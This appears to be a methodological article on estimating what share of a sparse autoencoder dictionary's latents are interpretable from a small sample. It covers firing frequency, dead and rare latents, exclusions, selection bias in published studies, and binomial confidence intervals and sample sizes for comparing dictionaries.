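# Estimating how interpretable a whole dictionary is from a sample of its latents

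## What does it mean to say that a dictionary is 80% interpretable?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. For every token (a word or piece of a word) that the language model reads, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation vector. The individual numbers, which are the outputs of single neurons, are hard to interpret. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. An SAE rewrites the vector as a sum of a few pieces from a much larger set, and researchers hope that each piece will have a single meaning that a person can state.

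The stock is the *dictionary*, and each piece in it is a *latent*. (Many papers call latents "features".) A latent has a fixed direction in activation space and an activation, a number that changes from token to token and is zero on most of them. The autoencoder approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{M} a_i(x)\, d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the direction of latent $i$, $a_i(x)$ is its activation, $b$ is a constant offset and $M$ is the number of latents. One half of the network, the encoder, computes the activations from $x$; the other half, the decoder, adds up the directions. Training rewards a close reconstruction and also holds down the number of latents in use at once. Bricken and colleagues did the second part with a penalty on the activations. TopK autoencoders keep only the $k$ largest activations on each token, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold below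 which an activation counts as zero. A transcoder has the same build but predicts a model component's output from its input, and everything below applies to it too.

Some latents respond mostly to one kind of input. One that Bricken and colleagues studied fires on Arabic script, which makes up 81% of the tokens that activate it but only 0.13% of the training tokens.

The share of latents that people can understand is a separate question from how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) work overall, because a latent can be easy to understand without being a true component of the model's computation. How well SAEs work is disputed. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) presents them as a scalable way to break activations into interpretable parts. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues ran SAEs on synthetic data with known features and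 found that they recovered only 9% of those features. At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that simple linear classifiers beat SAEs at detecting harmful intent in prompts, and their team gave fundamental work on SAEs a lower priority.

Nobody can settle this question by reading through the whole dictionary. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with between 512 and 131,072 latents. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million latents on activations from GPT-4. At one minute per latent, a person would need more than a year of 40-hour weeks for 131,072 latents and about 128 years for 16 million. Careful rating is also slow. Bricken and colleagues call theirs "labor intensive", and their annotator covered 162 latents and neurons in total.

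Language models rate latents faster than people do, but using them to rate a whole dictionary is still expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of one automated test at $588 per 100,000 latents with Llama 70b as the scorer. At that rate, running one test on the 16-million-latent dictionary would cost about $94,000. Researchers usually want to compare several dictionaries across several layers, which would multiply the cost, so they rate a sample of latents and generalise to the whole dictionary.

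### How often latents fire

The dictionary's *width*, $M$, is its number of latents. A latent *fires* on a token when its activation on that token is above zero. Its *firing frequency*, $f_i$, is the share of tokens in a stated dataset on which it fires. *L0* is the average number of latents that fire on a token.

These quantities are tied together. Picture a grid with a row for each of $T$ tokens and a column for each latent, and put a 1 wherever the latent fires on the token. L0 is the average row total, and $f_i$ is the average of column $i$. Adding up the ones by rows or by columns gives the same count, so

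$$\text{L0} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[a_i(x_t)>0] = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i$$

and the mean firing frequency is L0$/M$.

In real dictionaries, the average latent fires very rarely. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) used a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B with about 32,000 latents and an L0 of 57, so its average latent fires on about one token in 575. Another of their dictionaries, for Llama 3.1 8B, has about 131,000 latents and allows 32 to be active on each token, so its average latent fires on about one token in 4,100.

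The mean is a poor guide to how often any particular latent fires, though. Smith and colleagues point out that a training penalty on L0 is exactly proportional to the mean firing frequency, so it does not depend on the spread around that mean. Training can meet the same L0 target with latents that all fire rarely, or with a few that fire constantly and many that almost never fire. In the Llama dictionary, a single latent with a frequency of 0.3 would contribute as much to L0 as about 1,200 average latents.

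A latent at that level is a *dense latent*. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) uses the term for latents with frequencies above 0.1, a common cutoff.

A *dead latent* never fires on the evaluation data, or fires less often than some stated cutoff. Of the 4,096 latents in the dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 fired on none of 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million.

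Whether a latent counts as dead depends partly on the text used to test it. Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens of the RedPajama-v2 corpus through a Gemma 2 9B dictionary with 131,000 latents, in passages of 256 tokens, and on average 15% of the latents in a layer never fired. For the same dictionary, the figure was 5% with passages of 1,024 tokens, the length used in training, and 1% with 256-token passages from the Pile, which is closer to the training data. A reported firing frequency is therefore incomplete without the dataset and, it seems, the passage length.

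### How one latent gets its score

Published scores come from a few procedures. In one, human rating, a person reads passages on which the latent fires and grades how well a single explanation fits them. Bricken and colleagues' rubric also included the latent's effect on the model's output.

Two automated tests measure whether a written explanation predicts when a latent fires. In *detection*, a language model uses the explanation to predict which passages contain a token on which the latent fires. In *fuzzing*, some tokens in the passages are highlighted, and the model predicts whether those are the tokens on which the latent fires.

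*Intruder detection* tests a latent without using an explanation of it. A person or a language model sees five short passages, four on which the latent fires and one on which it does not, and has to pick the odd one out. Random guessing is correct 20% of the time.

Most of these procedures give each latent a score, but "80% interpretable" suggests that each latent either is or isn't interpretable, so somebody has to choose a cutoff. The choice can change the result a lot. When Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task themselves on 105 latents, one third of the latents scored above 80%, and one in seven scored below 30%. With a cutoff of 80%, a third of them count as interpretable, compared with about six in seven with a cutoff of 30%. The average accuracy was 64%, which is easy to misread as the share of latents that are interpretable.

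Suppose the cutoff is settled, and write $y_i = 1$ if latent $i$ passes and $y_i = 0$ if it fails. The *interpretable share* of the dictionary is the mean of the labels:

$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} y_i$$

This is a *uniform average*, because every latent counts equally. We could calculate $p$ exactly if we had a label for every latent, but we can only estimate it from labels for a hundred of them.

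### From the latents rated to the latents claimed

Survey statisticians distinguish four things that reports on dictionaries often conflate. The *population* is the set of latents that the claim is about. The *sampling frame* is the list from which the researcher draws, after any exclusions. The *sample* is the set of latents that get a score. The quantity to be estimated is a number, such as $p$, that anyone could compute exactly if they had a score for every latent in the population.

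Bricken and colleagues left the 168 dead latents and the 292 very rare ones out of their further analyses of the dictionary with 4,096 latents. Researchers commonly make exclusions like these. The remaining 3,636 latents, 89% of the dictionary, form the sampling frame. A random sample from this frame supports a claim about those 3,636 latents but gives no information about the other 460.

The gap between the frame and the whole dictionary can matter even when the exclusions look small. Suppose we found from a sample that exactly 80% of the frame's latents, or about 2,909, were interpretable. If none of the 460 excluded latents is interpretable, the share for the whole dictionary is 71%. If all of them are, it is 82%. Rating more latents from the same frame would not narrow that range, because it comes entirely from the excluded latents, which can never be sampled.

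### Four readings of "80%"

"80% interpretable" would be ambiguous even if we examined every latent, because the 80% could be a share of all latents, of the live ones, of those with enough examples to rate, or of the firings on a typical token.

A made-up dictionary with 100,000 latents and an L0 of 50 shows how much the four can differ. Its shares of silent and rare latents follow Paulo and colleagues' measurement on Gemma 2 9B, in which 15% of latents never fired in 10 million tokens and another 15% fired at most 200 times. The other numbers are invented. Within each group, interpretable and uninterpretable latents fire equally often.

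| Group of latents | Latents | Firings per token | Interpretable latents | Interpretable firings per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never fire | 15,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fire 1 to 200 times in 10 million tokens | 15,000 | 0.15 | 6,000 | 0.06 |
| Fire more often, but are not dense | 69,900 | 29.85 | 55,990 | 23.91 |
| Dense (20% of tokens each) | 100 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| Whole dictionary | 100,000 | 50 | 62,000 | 25.97 |

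A researcher who requires more than 200 firings before rating a latent will rate only latents from the 70,000 in the third and fourth rows. Of these, 56,000 are interpretable, so the researcher can truthfully report 80%.

There are 85,000 live latents, including the rare ones, and 62,000 of them are interpretable, which gives 73%. In practice this figure is harder to get than it looks in the table, because a rater has almost no evidence for judging a latent with three recorded firings. A real study would lack numbers like the 6,000 in the second row.

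Over all 100,000 latents, the share is 62%. This figure counts dead latents, those that never fire, as failures, as in the table, although they have no examples to interpret. Someone who regards dead latents as unused capacity would rather leave them out and report their number separately. Either choice is defensible, but a comparison between two dictionaries has to make the same choice for both. Otherwise, the dictionary with more dead latents gains or loses only because of how they are counted.

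The share of firings counts each firing rather than each latent, so a latent's weight is proportional to how often it fires. An average token in this dictionary has 50 active latents, of which about 26 (52%) are interpretable. The 100 dense latents cause most of the drop. They make up 0.1% of the dictionary but 40% of its firings, and only ten of them are interpretable.

So one dictionary, with one fixed set of labels, is 80%, 73%, 62% or 52% interpretable, depending on the measure. The figures need not fall in this order. If all 100 dense latents were interpretable and 90 of the less frequent latents in the third row were not, the total would still be 62,000. The first three figures would not change, but the share of firings would rise from 52% to 88%. A hundred latents have little effect on a count of latents, even when they do much of the firing.

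Weighting latents by firing frequency instead of equally can change the result of a real comparison. In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) compared ordinary transcoders with binary ones, whose activations can only be zero or one. They sampled 100 latents from each of four layers and scored them by fuzzing. The binary transcoders matched or beat the ordinary ones in every layer and at every sparsity level tested when all latents counted equally, but often did worse when the scores were weighted by firing frequency. The binary transcoders had more latents that fired extremely often, including one that fired on over half of all tokens, and those latents tended to score badly.

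## How have researchers chosen which latents to rate?

Quirke and colleagues' 100 latents per layer is a fairly typical sample size. Paulo and Belrose did the intruder task on 105 latents, and in *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) scored 128 of the 65,536 latents in each dictionary they trained, or one in 512.

With samples this small, the estimate depends heavily on how researchers chose the latents and which ones could not have been chosen. Published accounts vary in how fully they describe both. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) rated some latents drawn at random and others picked for their effect on a task, so their study has two rows below.

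| Study | Width | Latents rated | How the researchers drew them | What they left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 4,096 | Fewer than 162 (the 162 rated units include neurons) | At random | 168 dead latents and 292 very rare ones |
| Marks and colleagues, 2024, random set | 32,768 per dictionary | No number given | Uniformly at random | No rule given |
| Marks and colleagues, 2024, task sets | 32,768 per dictionary | 30 for each of two tasks | Largest estimated effect on the task | Every latent with a smaller effect |
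| Paulo and colleagues, 2024 | About 16,000 to 262,000 | More than 500 | No account in the main text | No rule in the main text |
| Jin and colleagues, 2026 | 65,536 | 128 per dictionary | Sampled, with no further detail in the main text | No rule in the main text |

For each latent, Paulo and colleagues took 100 passages on which it fires, ten from each tenth of its activation distribution, and 100 on which it does not. They describe less clearly how they chose the latents themselves. This hardly matters for their main purpose, which was to compare ways of writing and scoring explanations. They tried every method on the same latents, so even an unrepresentative set would have been the same for each method.

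Jin and colleagues compared five kinds of SAE at four levels of sparsity, using a separate sample of 128 latents from each of the 20 dictionaries. They concluded that their new training penalty does not significantly affect interpretability. However, their sampling did not protect this comparison from chance differences in the kinds of latents each sample contained.

### Anthropic's study of a 4,096-latent dictionary

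Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic began with latents they had picked by hand, including one for Arabic script and one for Hebrew. These showed that clearly interpretable latents exist. The researchers called them "cherry-picked" and then studied a random set to learn about the typical latent.

Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, scored latents and neurons blind. A neuron with several meanings can look as if it has only one when a rater sees only the passages that activate it most strongly. To guard against this, the team divided the range from zero to each unit's maximum activation into 11 equal intervals and drew examples uniformly across them. For each unit, Jermyn formed one hypothesis about what it responds to, then scored intervals separately against that hypothesis. He scored 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, or about 2.5 per unit.

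An interval could earn up to 14 points:

- up to 3 for his confidence in the hypothesis
- up to 5 for how well the strongly activating tokens fit it
- up to 3 for how well it matches the tokens that the unit makes more likely in the model's output
- 1 if some of those output tokens do not match, but their effects are clearly separate in size from the effects of those that do
- up to 3 for how specific the hypothesis is

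(The maxima add up to 15, but the single point is only available when the output tokens fall short of full marks.)

The median neuron scored 0, meaning Jermyn could not form a hypothesis. The median interval from a latent scored 12. Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable, though they called this judgement very subjective. Intervals with stronger activations fitted the hypotheses better than intervals with weaker ones.

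This is good evidence that latents in this dictionary are easier to understand than neurons, because the gap is so large, but it is much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of the share of latents that are interpretable. The median describes intervals rather than whole latents, one person did all the rating, and he saw fewer than 162 of the 3,636 latents in the sampling frame, or less than 5%. Bricken and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is small. They also put the whole dictionary online with an option to sort it randomly, so readers can draw and rate a new sample.

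To cover more latents, the team had the language model Claude write explanations and then use them to predict activations on 60 short passages per latent. Its predictions were significantly better for latents than for neurons. In a second test, Claude used the same explanations to judge which tokens a latent or neuron makes more likely. Its accuracy averaged 74% for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

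The team then repeated the tests on a control dictionary, trained on a copy of the language model in which the entries of each weight matrix had been shuffled. The real model's dictionary got better manual ratings, but the shuffled model's latents had a higher median score on predicting activations.

This happens because more of the scrambled model's latents fire on one particular token, and such latents are trivial to explain. Among latents not tied to a single token, those from the real model scored higher. Even perfectly random samples from each dictionary would not have removed this problem, since they would have reproduced the difference in make-up. The team found it by splitting the latents into these two groups and comparing the models within each group.

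### Why some latents never reach a rater

Dead latents have no examples for a rater to read. The 292 "ultralow density" latents in Anthropic's dictionary did fire, but fewer than 100 times each over 100 million examples. Bricken and colleagues set these aside partly because they suspected that such latents were an artifact of training.

Other teams rate only latents with a minimum amount of data. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, for example, used to sample uniformly from latents above a minimum firing frequency, because the rarest ones had too few examples to judge.

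A scoring procedure can impose a cutoff of this kind even if nobody writes one down. Suppose it needs $n$ passages on which a latent fires, and the researchers search $T$ tokens of text. A latent with firing frequency $f$ fires about $fT$ times, so it can supply enough passages only if

$$f \geq \frac{n}{T}$$

Paulo and colleagues used 40 passages to write an explanation and 100 more activating passages to score it, all from 10 million tokens. A latent therefore has to fire on at least one token in about 71,000 to supply all 140 passages. In practice it has to fire somewhat more often, because several firings often fall in the same passage.

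Jin and colleagues wrote each explanation from fewer passages, 15, but also searched less text, 2 million tokens. If a latent has to fire in all 15 passages, it must fire on at least one token in about 133,000 on average, not counting any passages needed to test the explanation.

When a latent has too few examples, researchers can drop it, replace it with another or score it on fewer examples. In the automated tests at Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues dropped a latent only if it had fewer than 20 examples in total. Each choice leads to a slightly different sampling frame, so readers can't be sure which population was sampled unless the paper reports the choice.

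A fixed cutoff can also remove different shares of latents from different dictionaries. In Paulo and colleagues' RedPajama-v2 sample, 30% of the latents in the Gemma dictionary with 131,000 latents fired no more than 200 times, compared with only about 10% in a dictionary with 16,000 latents on the same model. A researcher who required more than 200 firings would therefore compare the most frequent 70% of the larger dictionary with about the most frequent 90% of the smaller one.

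On the Pile, which is closer to the training data, the 30% fell to 15%. Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wider dictionary learned more latents that are specific to its training data. If that is right, evaluating on unfamiliar text shrinks the frame and tends to exclude those latents.

Excluding latents that rarely fire can also remove most of a dictionary. In a comment that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda described a replication on another one-layer model. He found no dead latents, but more than half of his latents belonged to a cluster in which each fired on fewer than one token in 10,000.

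### The bounds that an exclusion leaves

Let $e$ be the share of latents that the researchers exclude, $p$ the interpretable share among the rest and $q$ the interpretable share among the excluded ones. The interpretable share of the whole dictionary, $P$, is the average of $p$ and $q$, weighted by the size of each group:

$$P = (1-e)\,p + e\,q$$

Ratings from the frame tell us only about $p$. Setting $q$ to 0 and then to 1 gives

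$$(1-e)\,p \;\leq\; P \;\leq\; (1-e)\,p + e$$

The distance between the bounds is exactly $e$, whatever the value of $p$. The earlier range of 71% to 82% for Anthropic's dictionary is the case $e = 460/4{,}096$, with $p$ assumed to be 80% because the study did not report a share. The same assumption gives very different ranges for other exclusions:

| Exclusion | Share excluded ($e$) | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
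|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma dictionary with 16,000 latents, 200 firings or fewer on RedPajama-v2 | 10% | 72% | 82% |
| Anthropic's dictionary, dead and ultralow-density latents | 11% | 71% | 82% |
| Gemma dictionary with 131,000 latents, 200 firings or fewer on the Pile | 15% | 68% | 83% |
| The same dictionary, 200 firings or fewer on RedPajama-v2 | 30% | 56% | 86% |
| Half of a dictionary | 50% | 40% | 90% |

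These ranges treat $p$ as known exactly. In practice it comes from a sample, so its sampling error comes on top.

The 80% measured in the frame is near the top of every range. Subtracting $P$ from $p$ shows why:

$$p - P = e\,(p - q)$$

If a fraction $e$ of the dictionary is excluded from sampling and a fraction $p$ of the remaining latents is interpretable, using $p$ as the estimate for the whole dictionary can err in either direction. The estimate is too high by $ep$ if none of the excluded latents is interpretable, and too low by $e(1-p)$ if all of them are. With half the dictionary excluded and $p$ at 80%, it could be up to 40 percentage points too high but at most 10 points too low. For a given $e$, the possible overestimate grows as $p$ rises.

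The worst case is often too pessimistic, and information about the excluded latents can narrow the range. If dead latents count as failures, 168 of Anthropic's 460 excluded latents are settled, and only the 292 ultralow-density latents remain uncertain. The range then shrinks to between 71% and 78%. Bricken and colleagues looked at such latents in their dictionaries and had the impression, which they describe as anecdotal, that almost none are interpretable. That would put the share close to 71%. Searching more text for examples and rating a few dozen of the 292 would be a better basis for an estimate.

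### Choosing latents for what they do

Researchers who study a particular behaviour of a model usually look at the latents most involved in it. This is sensible for learning about the behaviour, but it gives a poor estimate of how interpretable the whole dictionary is. Marks and colleagues measured the difference by having people rate both these latents and randomly chosen ones.

One research team trained 19 SAEs on Pythia-70M, a small language model, covering its embeddings and three places in each of its six layers. Each SAE's dictionary has 32,768 latents, 64 times the number of entries in the activation vector. To find the latents behind a behaviour, the team estimated how much the model's output depends on each one.

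One behaviour was subject-verb agreement, where the model has to choose the right verb after a phrase such as "The athlete that the managers like". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, and measured how strongly the model preferred one verb form over the other. A latent's effect is the change in that preference when its activation on one sentence is replaced with its activation on the other. Testing every latent this way would take too long, so they used gradients to estimate the effects and selected the 30 latents with the largest estimates.

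The second set came from a classifier that predicts a person's profession from a short biography in the Bias in Bios dataset. Here a latent's effect is how much the classifier's output changes when the latent's activation is set to zero, and the researchers again took the top 30.

The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, recruited from an online channel. They saw the passages on which a unit fires and the output tokens it affects most, wrote a description and rated its interpretability from 0 to 100. Marks and colleagues did the same for neurons, with these average ratings:

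| | Random | Agreement task | Biography task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latents | 52.8 | 62.3 | 81.5 |
| Neurons | 32.6 | 30.2 | 36.0 |

Treating the biography latents as representative would overstate the average for random latents by almost 29 points, and treating the agreement latents as representative would overstate it by about 10. The two sets differ by 19 points even though they were selected by the same rule, so there is no standard correction for having picked latents by their effect.

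The selected neurons scored within four points of the random ones, so the gain seems to be specific to latents. If raters gave more points to anything connected with a recognisable task, the selected neurons should have gained too.

Part of the gap between the two tasks may come from the raters. Marks and colleagues noticed that the raters often described latents by topic, such as politics, and overlooked grammatical patterns, such as plural nouns. That habit would lower the ratings of latents for agreement more than those of latents for professions or gender.

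The exact numbers are uncertain because Marks and colleagues do not give the size of the random set or margins of error for the averages. Since 30 latents is a small group, the 10-point gap is less certain than the 29-point one. It is also unclear how they handled latents without examples. They report that between 12% and 45% of a dictionary's latents fired at least once in a batch of 512 tokens. The rest were not necessarily dead, because a latent that fires on one token in 1,000 has about a 60% chance of not firing in a batch that short.

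The general effect of unequal selection has a simple form. Let $s_i$ be the chance that latent $i$ enters the sample and $y_i$ its score, with $\bar s$ and $\bar y$ their averages over the dictionary. For a sample of fixed size, the expected average score differs from the dictionary's by

$$\frac{\sum_i s_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i} - \bar y = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(s, y)}{\bar s}$$

where the covariance measures whether latents with a higher chance of selection also tend to score higher. In a uniform draw every $s_i$ is the same, the covariance is zero and the sample is right on average. If the researchers exclude some latents and draw uniformly from the rest, $s_i$ is zero for the excluded ones, and the formula reduces to $e(p-q)$. When they take the top 30 by effect, $s_i$ is one for those 30 and zero for the other 620,000 or so in the 19 dictionaries. A larger sample under the same rule does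 not bring the average closer to the dictionary's until it begins to include the latents that the rule was passing over.

Choosing latents by looking at text is also a form of unequal selection. Bricken and colleagues published a view of their dictionary that lists every latent active on each token of 25 texts. A reader who browses it sees each latent about as often as it fires, so $s_i$ is roughly proportional to firing frequency. The reader's impression is therefore close to a frequency-weighted average, which would be 52% instead of 62% for the made-up dictionary of 100,000 latents described earlier.

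## How much can a few dozen latents tell us about the whole dictionary?

A uniform random draw removes the bias that comes from picking latents, but a sample of a few dozen can still be much more or less interpretable than the whole dictionary by chance. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, rated about 30 latents from each of 14 dictionaries. Where 80% of the 30 were interpretable, their 95% confidence interval for the whole dictionary runs from 61% to 92%.

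A 95% confidence interval is a range computed from the sample, using a method whose ranges would contain the true share in 95% of repeated samples.

### Where the margin of error comes from

Suppose a share $p$ of the latents in the sampling frame is interpretable. We draw $n$ of them at random, find that $k$ are interpretable, and estimate $p$ by $\hat p = k/n$. Each label is 1 with probability $p$ and 0 otherwise, so its variance is

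$$p(1-p)^2 + (1-p)(0-p)^2 = p(1-p)$$

Averaging $n$ independent labels divides the variance by $n$. The square root of the result is the standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the true share:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

When $n$ is large, $\hat p$ roughly follows a normal distribution, which puts it within 1.96 standard errors of $p$ in 95% of samples. We don't know $p$, so the usual formula uses $\hat p$ in its place:

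$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

If 80 out of 100 sampled latents are interpretable, the standard error is 4 percentage points and the 95% confidence interval is 80% plus or minus about 8 points. The margin shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many latents.

The dictionary's width, $M$, does not appear in the formula at all. It would appear in an exact version, because researchers don't draw the same latent twice, and this multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{(M-n)/(M-1)}$. The factor is close to 1 unless the sample is a sizeable part of the dictionary. These are the margins, in percentage points, for an estimate of 80%:

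| Latents rated | 4,096 latents in the dictionary | 131,072 latents | 16 million latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| 100 | 7.7 | 7.8 | 7.8 |
| 400 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A sample of 100 latents is 2.4% of the smallest dictionary and 0.0006% of the largest, yet it gives almost the same precision in both. Precision depends on how many latents a study rates, so rating only a tiny fraction of a huge dictionary is not a flaw. A sample of 30 is small for a dictionary of any size.

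The margin also depends somewhat on the share. With 100 latents, it is 9.8 points at a share of 50% and 5.9 points at 90%.

### When the usual formula fails

The formula gives misleading intervals when all or nearly all the latents in a small sample get the same label. If all 30 are interpretable, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to 100%, as if the sample had shown that every latent in the dictionary is interpretable. If 27, 28 or 29 of the 30 are interpretable, the upper limit is above 100%.

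The formula can also mislead in less extreme cases. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated how often the nominal 95% interval contains the true share. For a share of 20%, or equivalently 80% with the labels swapped, the interval contains it 94.6% of the time with a sample of 30 but only 92.8% of the time with a sample of 98. Coverage varies erratically with sample size because $k$ has to be a whole number. They also showed that coverage can drop to 87.5% even in very large samples that meet the condition many textbooks set for using the formula, which is that $np$ and $n(1-p)$ are both at least 5.

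The *Wilson interval* fixes most of this by leaving the unknown $p$ in the standard error. It consists of every $p$ for which $\hat p$ is within $z = 1.96$ standard errors:

$$|\hat p - p| \leq z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

Squaring both sides gives a quadratic equation in $p$, whose two solutions are the limits:

$$\frac{k + z^2/2}{n+z^2} \;\pm\; \frac{z\sqrt{n}}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p) + \frac{z^2}{4n}}$$

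The centre is slightly closer to 50% than $\hat p$ is, and the limits never go below 0% or above 100%.

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal approximation. Its lower limit is the share of interpretable latents in the dictionary at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing $k$ or more of them, and its upper limit is the share at which a sample would have a 2.5% chance of containing $k$ or fewer. If 24 of 30 randomly sampled latents are interpretable, for example, the lower limit is 61.4%, because a dictionary with that share would yield 24 or more in 2.5% of such samples.

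The three methods give these intervals for a sample of 30:

| Interpretable latents | Normal approximation | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 (60%) | 42.5% to 77.5% | 42.3% to 75.4% | 40.6% to 77.3% |
| 24 (80%) | 65.7% to 94.3% | 62.7% to 90.5% | 61.4% to 92.3% |
| 29 (97%) | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
| 30 (100%) | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.4% to 100% |

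The Clopper-Pearson interval contains the true share at least 95% of the time, whatever that share is, but this guarantee makes it wider. Brown and colleagues call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend the Wilson interval, or a similar Bayesian one, for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they suggest a shortcut that, for a 95% interval, amounts to adding two successes and two failures to the data before applying the usual formula. For 24 out of 30, this means using 26 out of 34, which gives an interval of 62% to 91%.

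More recent simulations in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) gave similar results. They covered benchmarks with few questions, but the same mathematics applies to small samples of latents. With 100 questions, the normal approximation's 95% intervals contained the true value 92.5% of the time, while Wilson and simple Bayesian intervals came close to their stated level even with smaller samples.

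### Thirty latents from every layer of GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model. They trained one SAE on the output of the attention heads in each layer, and two of them collectively inspected a random sample of live latents from each SAE. A latent counted as live if it fired at least once in 100,000 inputs.

For each latent, the raters saw the 20 examples that activate it most strongly and a random selection of weaker ones. They also saw which output tokens the latent promotes and which earlier tokens and attention heads contribute to it. They set a fairly high bar, such as a clear pattern in all 20 of the top examples and throughout the weaker ones. Kissane and colleagues report Clopper-Pearson intervals:

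| Layers | Interpretable | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 and 4 | 97% | 82.8% to 99.9% |
| 1 | 87% | 69.3% to 96.2% |
| 5 and 10 | 80% | 61.4% to 92.3% |
| 3, 6 and 9 | 77% | 57.7% to 90.1% |
| 7 | 70% | 50.6% to 85.3% |
| 11 | 63% | 43.9% to 80.1% |
| 8 | 60% | 40.6% to 77.3% |

(For layer 0 they give a lower limit of 82.2%, which fits 28 out of 29 latents better than 29 out of 30.)

The average over the 12 layers is 80%, and it is much more precise than any of the individual figures. If $\hat p_l$ is the share in layer $l$, the standard error of the average is

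$$\frac{1}{12}\sqrt{\sum_{l}\frac{\hat p_l(1-\hat p_l)}{30}} \approx 2.0 \text{ percentage points}$$

so the interval is roughly 76% to 84%. The average draws on about 360 latents instead of 30, and chance errors in different layers partly cancel, since some samples come out too high and others too low.

This precision applies only to the average. A mean of 80% could result from every layer being at 80%, or from half being at 100% and half at 60%. Determining whether the layers really differ needs a separate test. For layer 8 alone, the evidence is still 18 latents out of 30, so its true share could easily be 45% or 75%. The average also gives each layer equal weight, so it matches the share of all live latents only if the 12 dictionaries have the same number of live latents.

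The standard error of 2 points also treats these 12 layers as the entire population. For a claim about attention layers in similar models, the 12 layers are a small sample, and the spread of their scores gives a standard error of about 3.6 points.

### Telling two dictionaries apart

Comparing two dictionaries takes more data than describing one, because both estimates contain chance error. With independent samples, the variances add:

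$$\text{SE}_{A-B} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_A^2 + \text{SE}_B^2}$$

In GPT-2 Small, layer 5 scored 80% and layer 7 scored 70%. With 30 latents per layer, the difference is 10 points plus or minus 22, so we can't tell which layer is more interpretable.

Checking whether the two separate intervals overlap is a poor substitute for this calculation. With 200 latents in each sample, the intervals for 80% and 70% would still overlap slightly, at about 75% to 76%, but the interval for the difference would be roughly 2 to 18 points, which excludes zero.

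To plan a comparison, researchers choose a difference $\delta$ that they want to be able to detect, and a probability of detecting it, known as the *power*. A common choice is 80% power with a two-sided test at the 5% level. The observed difference then has to exceed 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference is $\delta$, the observed one is larger than $\delta$ minus 0.84 standard errors 80% of the time, so $\delta$ has to equal 2.80 standard errors. Solving for the number of latents per dictionary gives

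$$n = (1.96+0.84)^2\;\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{\delta^2}$$

This is a special case of the sample-size formula for benchmarks that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derived. For 80% against 70%, it gives $7.85 \times 0.37/0.01$, or about 290 latents per dictionary. Smaller differences quickly become expensive:

| True shares | Latents needed per dictionary |
|---|---|
| 80% and 60% | 80 |
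| 80% and 70% | 290 |
| 80% and 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% and 78% | 6,500 |

Typical studies fall well short of this. A real difference between 80% and 70% would come out as significant only about 15% of the time with 30 latents per dictionary and 38% of the time with 100. With 128, the number that Jin and colleagues used, the chance would be 46% for yes/no labels. (A graded score can need fewer latents if it varies less.)

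A result of "no significant difference" from samples this small is therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries are equally interpretable. To show that they are about equally interpretable, researchers can choose in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference lies within that limit in either direction. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses such tests to compare versions of a language model. These tests need large samples. If two dictionaries are both 80% interpretable, showing that they differ by less than 5 percentage points takes about 1,100 latents from each, again with 80% power and with the usual 90% confidence interval.

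### What pairing gains

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) contains one of the more careful comparisons of dictionaries. It tests whether the latents of a gated SAE are as interpretable as those of an ordinary SAE. A gated SAE has one part that determines whether a latent is active and another that estimates how strongly.

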